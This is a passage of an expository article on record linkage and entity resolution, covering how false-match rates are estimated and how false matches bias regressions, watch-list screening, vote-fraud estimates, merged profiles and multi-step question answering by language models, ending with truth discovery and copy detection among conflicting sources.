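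The two explanations can both be true. The Karpathy example fits either, since a familiar name may have switched off the refusal and the model may then have guessed. But they predict different results if the scoring changes. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, for example, 90% confident. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and "I don't know" earns 0. In the Brandt question, the true probability is 0.68. If the model's confidence is also 0.68 and it has been guessing only because guessing scored better than abstaining, it should now abstain. If its confidence doesn't account for the link and stands at 0.95, it will still answer. Its expected score would be 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points based on that confidence, but its actual average would be 0.68 − 0.32 × 9 = −2.2.

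The low uncertainty on ambiguous questions is some evidence for the missing factor. If models were only guessing, their sampled answers should vary at least as much on those questions as on clear questions they got wrong, but they varied less. Later training that made a model overconfident about everything would not explain why the same model's answers varied less on one kind of question than on the other.

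In Chen and Zhang's test, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to decide on nearly all pairs of bare names. The prompt both asked whether the two names meant the same person and let the model decline, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered. An experiment could vary them separately, using ordinary questions about namesakes. If permission to decline is enough to stop the merged answers, the incentive to guess was the main cause. If the model keeps merging until the prompt mentions that several people share the name, its confidence didn't account for the chance that the sources describe different people.

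## How do statisticians estimate a false-match rate without knowing the true matches?

The Anna Brandt example used an assumed probability of 0.7 that the information was about the right woman. In record linkage, statisticians estimate such probabilities from the files themselves. They usually start by calculating how strongly the agreement between two records counts as evidence that they belong together. The error estimates from this method are often far too low, so statisticians have developed several ways to check them.

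### Weighing the evidence for a pair

Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, set out the standard method in 1969. A program compares two records field by field, and each field has two probabilities:

- **m** is the probability that the field agrees if the records are about the same person. It is below 1 because clerks make typing errors and people change their names.
- **u** is the probability that the field agrees if the records are about different people. It is above 0 because strangers can share a surname or a birth year.

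Agreement on a field multiplies the odds of a match by m/u, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u). Fellegi and Sunter add the logarithms of these ratios to get a pair's weight, which ranks pairs in the same order as the odds do. A missing value adds nothing to the weight.

Suppose two files hold 10,000 records each and 5,000 people appear in both. There are 100 million possible pairs, and 5,000 of them are true matches, so the odds before any comparison are about 1 to 20,000. For surnames, let m be 0.95 and u 0.001, which gives a ratio of 950. For birth years, let m be 0.95 and u 0.0125, which gives 76. If both fields agree, the odds are

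(1/20,000) × 950 × 76 ≈ 3.6 to 1.

About 1,250 false pairs and 4,510 true pairs agree on both fields, so about 22% of the agreeing pairs are false matches. Agreement on both fields multiplies the odds of a true match by 72,200, but there were so many false pairs at the start that some still agree by chance.

Adding month of birth as a third field helps. Let its m be 0.95 and its u be one in twelve. The table shows the expected number of pairs for four of the eight possible agreement patterns.

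| Surname | Birth year | Birth month | True matches | False pairs | Odds of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | 4,287 | 104 | 41 to 1 |
| Agrees | Agrees | Differs | 226 | 1,146 | 1 to 5 |
| Agrees | Differs | Agrees | 226 | 8,229 | 1 to 36 |
| Differs | Agrees | Agrees | 226 | 104,057 | 1 to 461 |

If the program links only the pairs in the top row, 2.4% of its links are false, but it misses 713 of the 5,000 true matches. In Fellegi and Sunter's solution, the program links pairs above an upper threshold, rejects pairs below a lower one and sends those in between to a clerk. If the analyst sent the second row for review, clerks would have to examine 1,372 pairs to find 226 true matches.

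Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for given limits on two error rates, their rule leaves the fewest pairs for review. The two rates are the share of matching pairs that the program rejects and the share of non-matching pairs that it links, or B/(B+D) in the earlier table of outcomes. The theorem does not use the prior odds, but they strongly affect the share of links that are false. If both files were ten times larger, with 50,000 people in common, the prior odds would be 1 to 200,000. A rule that links pairs on surname and birth year would still link 0.00125% of non-matching pairs, but the share of its links that are false would rise from 22% to 73%.

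### Estimating m and u

An analyst rarely knows m and u in advance. Since nearly all pairs are non-matches, u is close to the share of all pairs that agree on the field. m is harder to estimate because nobody has identified the few pairs that are true matches.

Fellegi and Sunter found a way to calculate both from the files alone. With three fields, an analyst can count how often pairs agree on each field, on each combination of two and on all three. These seven counts give seven equations for seven unknowns: three values of m, three of u and the number of true matches. Analysts now usually fit such a model by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed agreements most probable (McVeigh, Spahn and Murray, 2020, *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking*).

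The equations assume that the fields are independent within each group of pairs. Among pairs of different people, agreement on surname must not make agreement on address more likely, and among true matches, an error in the surname must not make an error in the address more likely. With only three fields, estimating the seven unknowns uses all seven counts, so none are left to test the assumption.

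### Families break the assumption

People who live together often share a surname. Suppose each person in the first file lives with two other people whose records are in the second. This produces 20,000 pairs of different people with the same address, so u for the address is 0.0002. If surname and address were independent, only about 20 pairs of different people would agree on both. But if half the housemates are relatives with the same surname, there are 10,000 such pairs.

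Suppose the address agrees in 80% of true matches (m = 0.8), since some people move. About 3,800 true matches then agree on both surname and address. The independence formula gives 20 false matches among 3,820 agreeing pairs, a false-match rate of 0.5%. There are actually 10,000 false matches among 13,800 agreeing pairs, a rate of 72%.

Adding the birth year removes most of the relatives but doesn't correct the estimate. If 3% of the related pairs were born in the same year, because they are twins or couples of the same age, 300 false matches remain among about 3,900 links. The actual rate is 7.7%, but the formula gives about one in 14,000 because it treats the shared address as independent evidence, even though the shared surname already made a shared address likely.

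Dependence also affects missed matches. A person who marries may change surname and address at the same time, so more true matches disagree on both fields than the formula predicts.

Fellegi and Sunter warned that without independence the weights "would lose their probabilistic interpretations", but they believed the linkage would still work well if the files contained enough identifying information. A program can rank pairs in roughly the right order and still assign them badly wrong probabilities. Fellegi and Sunter also let an analyst treat related items, such as street and house number, as one field, which handles dependence within an address but not between the address and the surname.

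In *Proposed Improvement in Computer Matching Techniques*, Belin used data from a 1986 test census in Los Angeles to compare the false-match rates an operator had asked for with the rates observed. He proposed calibrating the procedure against real results.

### Reviewing a sample by hand

The most direct check is to draw a random sample of links and have people decide which are wrong. If reviewers find 10 false matches among 200 links, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 8%. To halve the width of that interval, they would have to review four times as many links.

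The method needs no assumption about independence, but it assumes that the reviewers are right. As Haque and Mengersen point out, review is slow and expensive, and even a reviewer can't always identify the correct link. If the records contain only a common name and a birth year, a person has no more information than the program had. Reviewers help most when they can see something the program did not use, such as an original document or all the similar records in both files.

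People also make errors when they match records. Eustat's seminar slides, *Record Linkage*, compare fully manual matching in 1988 with computer-assisted matching in 1990. In 1988, 3,000 clerks took six months and had a false-match rate of 5%. In 1990, a computer made 75% of the matches, 200 clerks did the rest in six weeks, and the false-match rate was 0.2%.

A sample of links also contains no missed matches. To find those, reviewers would have to search the pairs the program rejected, where true matches are extremely rare.

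### Two overlapping curves

Belin and Rubin (1995), in *A Method for Calibrating False-Match Rates in Record Linkage*, modelled the total weights rather than the separate fields. They treated the weights of candidate pairs as a mixture of two groups, true matches with mostly high weights and false matches with mostly lower ones. If a share q of the candidates is false, the false-match rate above a cutoff c is

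q F(c) / [q F(c) + (1 − q) T(c)],

where F(c) is the share of false matches with weights above c, and T(c) is the same share for true matches.

In an invented example, 20% of the candidates are false. Their weights follow a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and the true matches' weights follow one with mean 10 and the same standard deviation. With a cutoff of 6, the program misses 2.3% of the true matches, and 0.6% of the links it accepts are false. Lowering the cutoff to 4 raises the false-match rate to 3.8% and reduces the share of true matches missed to 0.1%. The fitted curves give the false-match rate for every cutoff, so the analyst can choose a cutoff before accepting any links.

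Real weights seldom follow bell curves, so Belin and Rubin first transformed each group's weights to make them closer to normal. They then fitted the mixture with an algorithm that alternates between estimating which group each pair belongs to and adjusting the curves. The method performed well on census data. In simulations that violated its assumptions, it slightly overstated the false-match rate on average, which is safer than understating it.

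Dependence between fields does less harm with this method, because the curves are fitted to weights that already reflect it. But the analyst needs pairs with known status to learn the shape of each group. Haque and Mengersen (2020), in *Assessing the accuracy of individual link with varying block sizes*, note that poor training data will distort the estimates. The method may also fail if one group's weights have several peaks. False matches could easily have two, one for pairs of strangers and another, at higher weights, for pairs of relatives.

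The US Census Bureau found a cheaper way to get training data than using clerks. In *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System*, Layne, Wagner and Rothhaas (2014) took records whose Social Security numbers the bureau had verified, removed the numbers, and ran the records through the bureau's matching program, which uses names, birth dates and addresses. They counted a false match whenever the program chose a different person from the one the number identified.

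This gives a large set of labelled pairs without manual review. However, the bureau needs the program mainly for records with no number or one that failed verification. Those records may also contain more errors in names and dates, in which case the rate for verified records would be too optimistic.

Winkler's *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates* offers a method that needs no labelled pairs, for files where most true matches are well separated from other pairs. He considers the general problem "likely impossible" without training data and exceptionally difficult even with it. If the weight distributions for matches and non-matches overlap heavily, many different mixtures fit the observed weights about equally well but give different false-match rates.

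### Counting the links to each record

A method from Statistics Canada needs neither labelled pairs nor independent fields, though it makes other assumptions. Suppose one file is a complete census without duplicates. Each record in the other file then has exactly one true partner, so a record with three links must have at least two false ones. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) builds on this connection between the number of links and linkage errors.

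In the simplest case, each record finds its true partner with probability p and also collects an average of λ false links, which occur rarely and independently. The number of links per record then has

mean = p + λ and variance = p(1 − p) + λ.

The mean minus the variance is p². If records have 1.15 links on average, with a variance of 0.2475, then p² is 0.9025, so p is 0.95 and λ is 0.20. The false-match rate is 0.20/1.15, or about 17%, which the analyst can calculate without checking any pairs.

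Someone named Smith will have more false links than someone with a rare name, so one value of λ won't fit everyone. Dasylva and colleagues therefore divide records into several unobserved classes, each with its own p and λ. They also extend the method to cases where both files are incomplete. Their model assumes that the decision to link two records doesn't depend on any other record. Many programs violate this assumption because they allow each record only one link and choose the best candidate.

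### Adding people who do not exist

Robach and colleagues test a linkage program by giving it records that cannot have a true match. They borrowed the idea from protein research, where scientists add decoy sequences to a database and count how many the search software wrongly identifies. Researchers could test language models with invented entities in a similar way.

The analyst generates artificial records that resemble those in the larger file, adds them to that file and runs the linkage as usual. Any link to an artificial record must be false. The estimated false-match rate is

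(links to artificial records × real records in the larger file / artificial records) / links between real records.

For example, an analyst adds 1,000 artificial records to a file of 10,000 real ones. The program makes 46 links to artificial records and 4,600 links between real ones. Since there are ten times as many real records, the analyst expects about 460 of the 4,600 links to be false, so the estimated false-match rate is 10%.

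Robach and colleagues require that the artificial records match nobody, that their fields follow the same distribution as the real ones, and that adding them hardly disturbs the linkage. They recommend adding artificial records equal to 10% of the larger file's size, because smaller numbers gave less stable estimates, and repeating the procedure several times. Adding more artificial records led the programs to make fewer links and fewer errors.

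They tested the method on two surveys with identifiers that revealed the true matches. One was an Italian household survey with about 15,000 to 16,500 records per file, and the other was an American survey of older people. They linked the files on a few coarse fields such as sex, birth year and region, which explains the high error rates. The table compares their estimates with those from the linkage programs' own match probabilities, where available.

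| Survey | Program | True false-match rate | Estimate from artificial records | Estimate from the program's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | BRL | 0.23 | 0.20 | – |
| Italian | fastLink | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Italian | FlexRL | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| American | fastLink | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| American | FlexRL | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

On average, the estimates from artificial records were off by about 15% of the true false-match rate. The largest relative error was for northern Italy, where BRL's true rate was 7% and the estimate was about 17%. An error like that could lead an analyst to reject a good linkage. The programs' own probabilities could be far less accurate. Those from fastLink implied that 13% of its Italian links were false, but 70% were.

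Robach and colleagues then applied the method to the Netherlands Perinatal Registry, which records births but has no identifier that connects siblings. They linked first-born to second-born children in North Holland by the mother's birth date, the children's birth dates and the postcode. All three programs linked about 65% of the records in the smaller file, with an estimated false-match rate of at most 0.01.

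Nobody knows the true matches in the registry, so the Dutch figure is an estimate and doesn't test the method. The figure is plausible because a mother's exact birth date and the date of her previous delivery together identify her far better than the Italian fields identified people. But the researchers restricted the sample to complete records of single births to mothers from the most common ethnic group, among other conditions. The rate could be higher in the full registry, where records have gaps and twins share a mother and a birth date.

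The first two requirements can also conflict. If the software generating the records draws each field independently, it will rarely produce someone with the surname and address of a real family, so the estimate will miss false matches between relatives. If the software follows the real combinations too closely, it will produce near-copies of people who do have a true match. The program will link these copies, and the estimate will count those links as errors. The Italian and American tests used neither surnames nor street addresses, so their results don't show how well the method works for families.

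### An average that hid the movers

McVeigh and colleagues needed a hand review to see which of two programs they could trust. They wanted to know how many Californians changed party between 1932 and 1936, during Franklin Roosevelt's first term. Counties in California printed the name, address, occupation and party of every registered voter. For Alameda County, they had 259,162 records from 1932 and 288,087 from 1936, which software had extracted from scanned pages, often misreading letters. They did not use party to link the files, because that would have favoured matches between records with the same party.

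One of the programs was fastLink, which estimates a match probability for each pair and then removes links that match a voter to two records. The other was the researchers' own Bayesian model, which calculates probabilities for whole sets of links and allows each voter at most one match from the start. The researchers set the probability threshold for accepting a link at 0.9 for fastLink and 0.5 for the Bayesian model.

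The researchers registered the review's design beforehand. A reviewer examined 800 pairs without knowing which program had linked them, and saw similar records from both files for comparison. The sample covered links made by both programs, by the Bayesian model alone and by fastLink alone, with separate samples for people whose address had changed. The researchers then weighted each group by its actual size.

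| Links | Number, Bayesian model | Share false | Number, fastLink | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address changed | 32,801 | 0.06 | 35,912 | 0.46 |
| Address similar or missing | 99,530 | 0.12 | 43,316 | 0.11 |
| All | 132,331 | 0.11 | 79,228 | 0.27 |

Nearly all of the gap between fastLink's overall rate of 0.27 and the other program's 0.11 came from people who seemed to have moved. They made up 45% of fastLink's links but, by these figures, 78% of its false matches. The two programs did about equally well on people who had not moved, with no statistically significant difference between them.

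Movers are hard to link because the address, the best evidence after the name, no longer agrees. A program must rely on the name and occupation, and another voter with the same name may fit just as well. The Bayesian model had the opposite pattern, with a higher false-match rate among people who had not moved. Relatives at the same address may account for some of these errors, although voters with missing addresses also counted as not having moved.

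The reviewer could not decide whether 49 of the 800 pairs were true matches, so the table leaves them out. If all 49 were false matches, the overall rates would be 0.14 and 0.29. The Bayesian model's rate for movers would nearly triple, from 0.06 to 0.17, because most of the undecided pairs were movers.

The Bayesian model's one-partner rule is a more likely reason for the gap than the different thresholds or the assumption that fields are independent. Since fastLink does not apply such a rule while it estimates probabilities, the probabilities of one voter's possible matches can add up to more than 1. The thresholds don't explain the gap, because the Bayesian model found more matches than fastLink at any given false-match rate. The independence assumption doesn't explain it either, because both models make it. McVeigh and colleagues also ruled out differences in how the programs selected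 and compared pairs as the main cause.

If fastLink's probabilities had been accurate, a threshold of 0.9 would have kept the false-match rate below 10%. The actual rate was higher overall, and much higher among people who had moved house. Even an accurate overall estimate could have misled a historian who used the links to study those people.

The overall error rate also depends on how many movers the files contain. If only 10% of fastLink's links had involved movers, with the same error rates in each group, the overall rate would have been 14%, even though nearly half of the movers' links would still have been wrong. A random sample of 200 links would then have included only about 20 for movers, too few to estimate their error rate reliably. Reviewers who suspect that one group is harder to link need to sample it separately, as McVeigh and colleagues did.

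## What does a small false-match rate do to the conclusions drawn?

The harm from false matches depends on what the linked records are used for. If one link in ten is wrong, a study of schooling and income might find nine-tenths of the real effect. A search for terrorists among bank customers could make far fewer mistakes per person and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. The damage can also grow after linking, since one wrong link can join whole groups of records, and one wrong identification can undermine every later step of an argument.

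### Weakened associations

Suppose one file records people's years of schooling, x, and another records their yearly income. On average, each extra year of schooling goes with 2,000 euros more income. In thousands of euros, the expected income is a + bx, where the slope b is 2. A program links the files, but a share q of the people get the income of a randomly chosen stranger. The stranger's income has nothing to do with x, so its expected value is simply the average income, m. The expected income in the linked file is therefore

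(1 − q)(a + bx) + qm.

The slope is now (1 − q)b. With q = 0.1, it falls from 2 to 1.8. A larger file doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong slope more precise.

In *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* (2017), Briscolini, Di Consiglio and colleagues credit Neter, Maynes and Ramanathan with first showing, in 1965, how linkage errors affect regression. If the errors are random and the false-match rate q is known, the analyst can correct the slope by dividing it by 1 − q. In practice, some links are much more doubtful than others, so later methods use a probability for each possible link.

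Scheuren and Winkler (1993) used these probabilities to estimate the bias and subtract it. They considered only the two most probable partners for each record to keep the calculation manageable. Kamat and Gutman explain that their correction reduces the bias but does not remove it.

Lahiri and Larsen (2005) changed the regression to use an average of the possible schooling values, weighted by the probability that each is the correct match. If an income record belongs with probability 0.9 to someone with 16 years of schooling and with probability 0.1 to someone with 10, the regression uses 15.4 years. These averages differ less from one another than the original values do. In the random example, they differ by only 0.9 times as much, so the slope is 1.8/0.9 = 2 again.

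The correction is only as accurate as the probabilities it uses. Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026), in *FlexRL*, linked the 2012 and 2014 rounds of an Italian household survey for one region, Emilia-Romagna. Of the links, 16% were false, but the program's probabilities implied 2% and the test with artificial records gave 10%. If the 16% were random errors, a true slope of 2 would appear as 1.68. Correcting for 2% would raise it only to 1.71, and correcting for 10% to 1.87. Robach and colleagues expected the program's estimate to be biased because it assumes that the fields are independent, whereas occupation is related to sex.

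### Errors that are not random

Wrong partners usually resemble the right ones, since the program chose them for agreeing on things like age, sex and postcode. Those fields often have something to do with the subject of the study. Robach and colleagues therefore write the observed slope as a mixture:

observed slope = (1 − q) × slope among true matches + q × slope among false matches.

This holds if x has the same mean and variance in both groups. Random errors make the last slope zero. If that slope is 1 instead, the observed slope in the schooling example is 1.9. If it is 3, the observed slope is 2.1, which exaggerates the effect.

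False matches can also create an association where none exists. Suppose two groups of 10,000 people each have 100 deaths. Many members of one group share a few common surnames, so a program wrongly links 1% of its living members to a stranger's death record. In the other group, it makes this mistake for only 0.1%. If the program also finds every real death, it reports 199 deaths in the first group and about 110 in the second. The first group's death rate therefore seems 81% higher, although the real rates are the same.

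In a medical trial, false links can shrink the measured effect by a larger percentage than the share of links that are wrong. *Causal Record Linkage* (2026) shows that false links between treatment groups pull the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points, and one in ten patients in each group is linked to the result of a patient in the other group. The treated group looks one point worse and the untreated group one point better, so the measured effect is 8 points, which is 20% too low even though 10% of the links are wrong.

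False matches bias estimates of population size downward. Statisticians can estimate a population from two incomplete lists by multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the overlap. With lists of 8,000 and 5,000 people and 4,000 on both, the estimate is 10,000. If 400 false matches inflate the overlap to 4,400, the estimate falls to about 9,090, and the lists seem to cover more of the population than they do. Dasylva and colleagues point out that missed matches bias the estimated coverage in the other direction.

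A stricter threshold does not fully solve any of these problems, because the remaining records may be less typical of the population, as Robach and colleagues warn.

The evidence for these biases comes from linked files. The same algebra would apply to a table that a language model compiled from its own knowledge, but the errors would probably not be random. Models tend to replace an obscure person's facts with those of a famous namesake, so a table of scientists and their prizes might credit obscure scientists with too many prizes.

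### Rare attributes

Suppose an agency checks a million people against a list of 100 of them who are wanted for serious crimes. The program finds all 100. Everyone else has a 0.1% chance of agreeing with somebody on the list by coincidence, which gives

999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false flags.

About ten out of eleven flags are wrong, although the program correctly clears 99.9% of innocent people. The agency would need a coincidence rate of 0.01% to reduce this to one false flag for each true one. If the list named only ten of the million people, about 99% of the flags would be false at the original rate of 0.1%.

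The credit bureau TransUnion's watch-list alerts worked much like this. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, the bureau compared only first and last names with a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. If both names matched, it put an alert on the person's credit report. The Court noted that thousands of law-abiding Americans share a first and last name with someone on the list.

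Sergio Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) reports that only 1,853 of them were shown to have had their alerts sent to third parties. A jury awarded more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to $40 million, according to SCOTUSblog. In June 2021 the Supreme Court overturned that judgment 5–4, ruling that only people who had suffered concrete harm could claim damages in federal court. The ruling limited who could sue over a false match but did not change the number of false matches.

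Matching on birth date as well as name makes coincidental matches much less likely, but a large enough file will still contain many. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) estimates how many Americans voted twice in the 2012 presidential election. The 2017 version (Goel and colleagues) reports more than two million pairs of vote records with the same first name, last name and date of birth. Their statistical model estimates how many such pairs would arise by chance, and it implied that only about one voter in 4,000 had voted twice. With some 129 million votes cast, that is roughly 32,000 people, equivalent to fewer than 2% of those pairs.

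Even that figure may be too high, since clerks sometimes mark the wrong person as having voted. An error rate of 1.3% would be enough to explain all the apparent double votes.

Goel and colleagues also examined a proposal to prevent double voting by deleting the older of two registrations with the same name and birth date. Using data from states that had shared social security numbers, they found that this could impede about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented. Some of those 300 may involve correct matches, since someone registered in two states who votes only once could also lose the registration they use. The ratio therefore measures the harm of acting on the matches, which can be greater than the false-match rate alone suggests.

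Language models have made errors of this kind, as in the overview that wrongly described Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender. Even a model that rarely mistakes one person for another could have a high ratio of false accusations to true ones, because most people have no serious conviction to report.

### Chains of links

If records A and B belong to the same person, and B and C do too, then so do A and C. A program that applies this rule can turn one mistake into many. Suppose it has correctly gathered 40 pages about the judge Anna Brandt and 25 about the glaciologist of the same name. If it then wrongly links one page from each group, it will treat all 65 pages as being about one woman, which creates 40 × 25 = 1,000 false pairs.

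The program needed 39 links to connect the first group and 24 to connect the second. The one wrong link brings the total to 64, for a false-match rate of 1.6%. But the merged group of 65 pages contains 2,080 pairs, and 48% of them falsely match pages about different women. An analyst who checked a sample of the links would probably find nothing wrong, even though the merged profile combines two women's lives.

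This is also why false matches in a large group deserve more attention than the same number spread across small groups. A wrong link between two single pages makes only one false pair.

Allowing each record at most one match prevents such groups when two files are linked, but errors can still spread. Bukke and Slawski (2025) note in *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* that, under this rule, linking one pair can affect the linking of another. If the judge's hospital record is linked to the glaciologist's entry in a death register, the glaciologist's own hospital record must be left unlinked or linked to someone else's entry.

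For language models, the growth from one link to 1,000 pairs is an inference from record linkage. It should apply directly to systems that sort documents by entity before the model answers, because they build groups the same way. Whether it applies to knowledge stored in a model's parameters is less clear, because a model can confuse two women in one answer and keep them apart in the next.

### Reasoning in several steps

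Answering a question that takes several steps requires identifying the right entity at each one. If a model does this with probability 0.95 at each of five steps, and the steps are independent, it gets all five right with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

*MARCH* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,209 questions that take several steps to answer and contain an ambiguity. One asks for the best-selling pickup from the company that makes the Mustang. The company could be Ford, which makes the Mustang car and sells pickup trucks, or Fender, which makes the Mustang guitar and sells pickups, the devices that turn string vibrations into an electrical signal. If a model settles on Ford at the first step, nothing prompts it to consider the other meaning of "pickup". If the user meant the guitar, each later step can be accurate and still concern the wrong company.

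Each question has two correct short answers, one for each reading. The table shows what percentage of the correct short answers appeared in the responses, averaged over three models (Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1). For comparison, it includes ASQA, an older set of ambiguous questions that need only one step.

| Method | One step (ASQA) | Several steps (MARCH) |
|---|---|---|
| Search once, then answer | 76.0 | 22.5 |
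| Alternate between reasoning and searching (ReAct) | 82.3 | 21.8 |
| List the possible readings, then search for each (CLARION) | 91.2 | 33.1 |

Two people with web access scored 73% on a sample of 60 MARCH questions.

Park and colleagues attribute the drop to early choices that spread, since a wrong entity at the first step determines what the model searches for at the second. That is plausible, but they did not record the step at which each answer went wrong. The two sets of questions also differ in other ways. On MuSiQue, the multi-step question set from which they drew MARCH, the same three methods gave exactly the expected answer only 6% to 17% of the time, so multi-step questions are evidently hard even when they are not selected for ambiguity. The scoring also penalizes a response that leaves out one reading as much as one that mixes the two.

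One result does support their explanation. With Qwen3, CLARION found 46.5% of the answers when the ambiguity came from an unnecessary condition in the question, but 33.9% when a name or word had several meanings. An unnecessary condition usually doesn't change which entities the question is about, while a different meaning leads the search to different entities. With DeepSeek, the gap was only about four percentage points.

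In *DEEPAMBIGQA*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, questions such as which films the cast members of *City of God* had directed, where two films have that title. GPT-5 found 71% of the correct answers when the question had no ambiguous name and 48% when it had one. The ambiguous questions needed slightly fewer steps on average, so extra steps don't explain the difference. But 91% of the answers GPT-5 gave to the ambiguous questions were correct, almost the same share as for the others. It mostly overlooked one of the things that shared a name, which is an omission rather than a false merge.

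Other tests did find models substituting one entity for another. In an example from *NovelHopQA* (2025), which uses long stories, the model answered a four-step question about which knight had secured a bridge by naming Sir Percival instead of Sir Galahad. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) examined where long chains of reasoning break down. In one 50-step task, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name. A few error types like this one became more common as the chains grew longer, while the others hardly changed.

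The figure of 77% is only a rough guide to any of these tests. If all five steps depend on one decision, such as which Anna Brandt the question is about, the model gets them all right 95% of the time. But a model that scores 95% on separate questions could also fall below 77% on the chain. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) studied cases where a model answered every single-step question correctly but failed when one question combined them. The facts needed for the later steps had not become active enough inside the model.

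Experiments show that models struggle when a task combines ambiguous names with several steps, and that they sometimes swap one entity for another partway through. But *MARCH* and *DEEPAMBIGQA* do not show how often a false merge at one step leads to a false final conclusion.

### Carrying the doubt forward

Most analysts link their files once and then treat every link as certain. Statisticians have developed ways to keep the doubt in the calculation.

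In multiple imputation, the analyst draws several plausible sets of links, repeats the whole analysis with each, and combines the results. Suppose five sets give slopes of 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0, each with a standard error of 0.1. The combined slope is the average, 1.8. Kamat and Gutman give the rule for its variance:

average squared standard error + (1 + 1/M) × variance between the slopes,

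where M is the number of sets. Here that is 0.01 + 1.2 × 0.025 = 0.04, so the standard error is 0.2. An analyst who had used only one set of links would have reported half the real uncertainty.

The average can still be too low, because every set contains some false matches. Kamat and Gutman therefore advise including the relationships under study in the model that links the records. Briscolini and colleagues do this by estimating the links and the regression together. If a link would pair 20 years of schooling with an improbably low income, the model gives it less weight.

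This can improve both the links and the slope, but if the assumed relationship is wrong, the model will favour false links that agree with it. McVeigh and colleagues avoided a similar problem by leaving party out of their comparison of voter records.

Analysts often receive only the finished file, without the original records or any link probabilities. For such files, Bukke and Slawski treat each row as either a correct link, whose income follows the regression, or a wrong one, whose income could be anyone's. Their method alternates between estimating the probability that each row is wrong and refitting the regression with less weight on doubtful rows. A row with a 30% chance of being wrong gets a weight of 0.7. Earlier versions assumed that errors were unrelated to the variables in the regression. The new version lets the chance of an error depend on those variables, so it can allow for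 older people being harder to link, for example.

CLARION is a rough counterpart for language models, since it keeps several readings of a question open while it searches. When Park and colleagues removed the step that rewrites the question for each reading, Qwen3's score fell from 38.7% to 25.1%. CLARION lists the readings but does not estimate how probable each one is. For a question about Anna Brandt, it could describe both women but not tell the user that the judge was the more likely subject.

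## How should conflicting sources be combined, and when do copies mislead?

Records about the same person often disagree. If three files give three salaries, an analyst could use the average, the median, the highest or the most recent figure. *Big Data is not the New Oil* (2021) warns that this choice can change the results substantially. Resolving such conflicts is one meaning of "data fusion". Survey statisticians also use the term for statistical matching, which joins files that cover different people.

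### Estimating accuracy and truth together

The simplest way to settle a conflict is to count the sources for each value, but more accurate sources deserve more weight. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false at the start. A source that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds in favor of its answer by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so five independent sources that agree give odds of 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. A single source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9, while five independent sources that agree but are each right only 60% of the time multiply them by about 7.6 (1.5⁵).

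If a question has n possible wrong answers, all equally likely, two sources will rarely give the same wrong one. Agreement is then stronger evidence, and a source with accuracy A multiplies the odds of the answer it gives by nA/(1 − A). With 100 possible wrong answers and 80% accuracy, the factor is 400.

Analysts rarely know how accurate their sources are. They could measure it if they knew the true values, but those are what they want to find. Truth discovery methods estimate both together:

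1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, such as 0.8.
2. Use these accuracies to calculate how probable each value is.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values it gives.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

A source gains weight if it often agrees with other good sources and loses weight if it is often alone. This weighting fails badly if the sources agree because they copied from one another.

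### Detecting copies through shared errors

If four of the five sources had copied the first, they would add no evidence. The odds would be 4 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1, and the probability that the claim is true would be 80% instead of 99.9%. False stories spread through copying. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report that United Airlines had gone bankrupt again.

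*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method for finding copies when nobody has recorded who copied whom. In its example, five sources list where five computer scientists work. Only source 1 is right about all five. Sources 4 and 5 copied source 3 and added some mistakes of their own.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
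|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

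A simple vote gives the wrong answer for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy. Weighting the sources by accuracy doesn't help, because sources 3 and 4 agree with the majority most often, so they look the most accurate.

The method looks for shared errors. Two good sources will often give the same true value, but they should rarely make the same mistake. Suppose independent sources are wrong 20% of the time, there are 100 possible wrong values, and a copier copies 80% of its values. These are the settings that Dong and colleagues used in a later test with real data. The probability that two sources share a particular kind of value is then:

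| | If independent | If one copied the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true value | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Same false value | 0.0004 | 0.16 | 400 |

One shared error is therefore far stronger evidence of copying than a dozen shared true claims. Each disagreement divides the odds of copying by 5.

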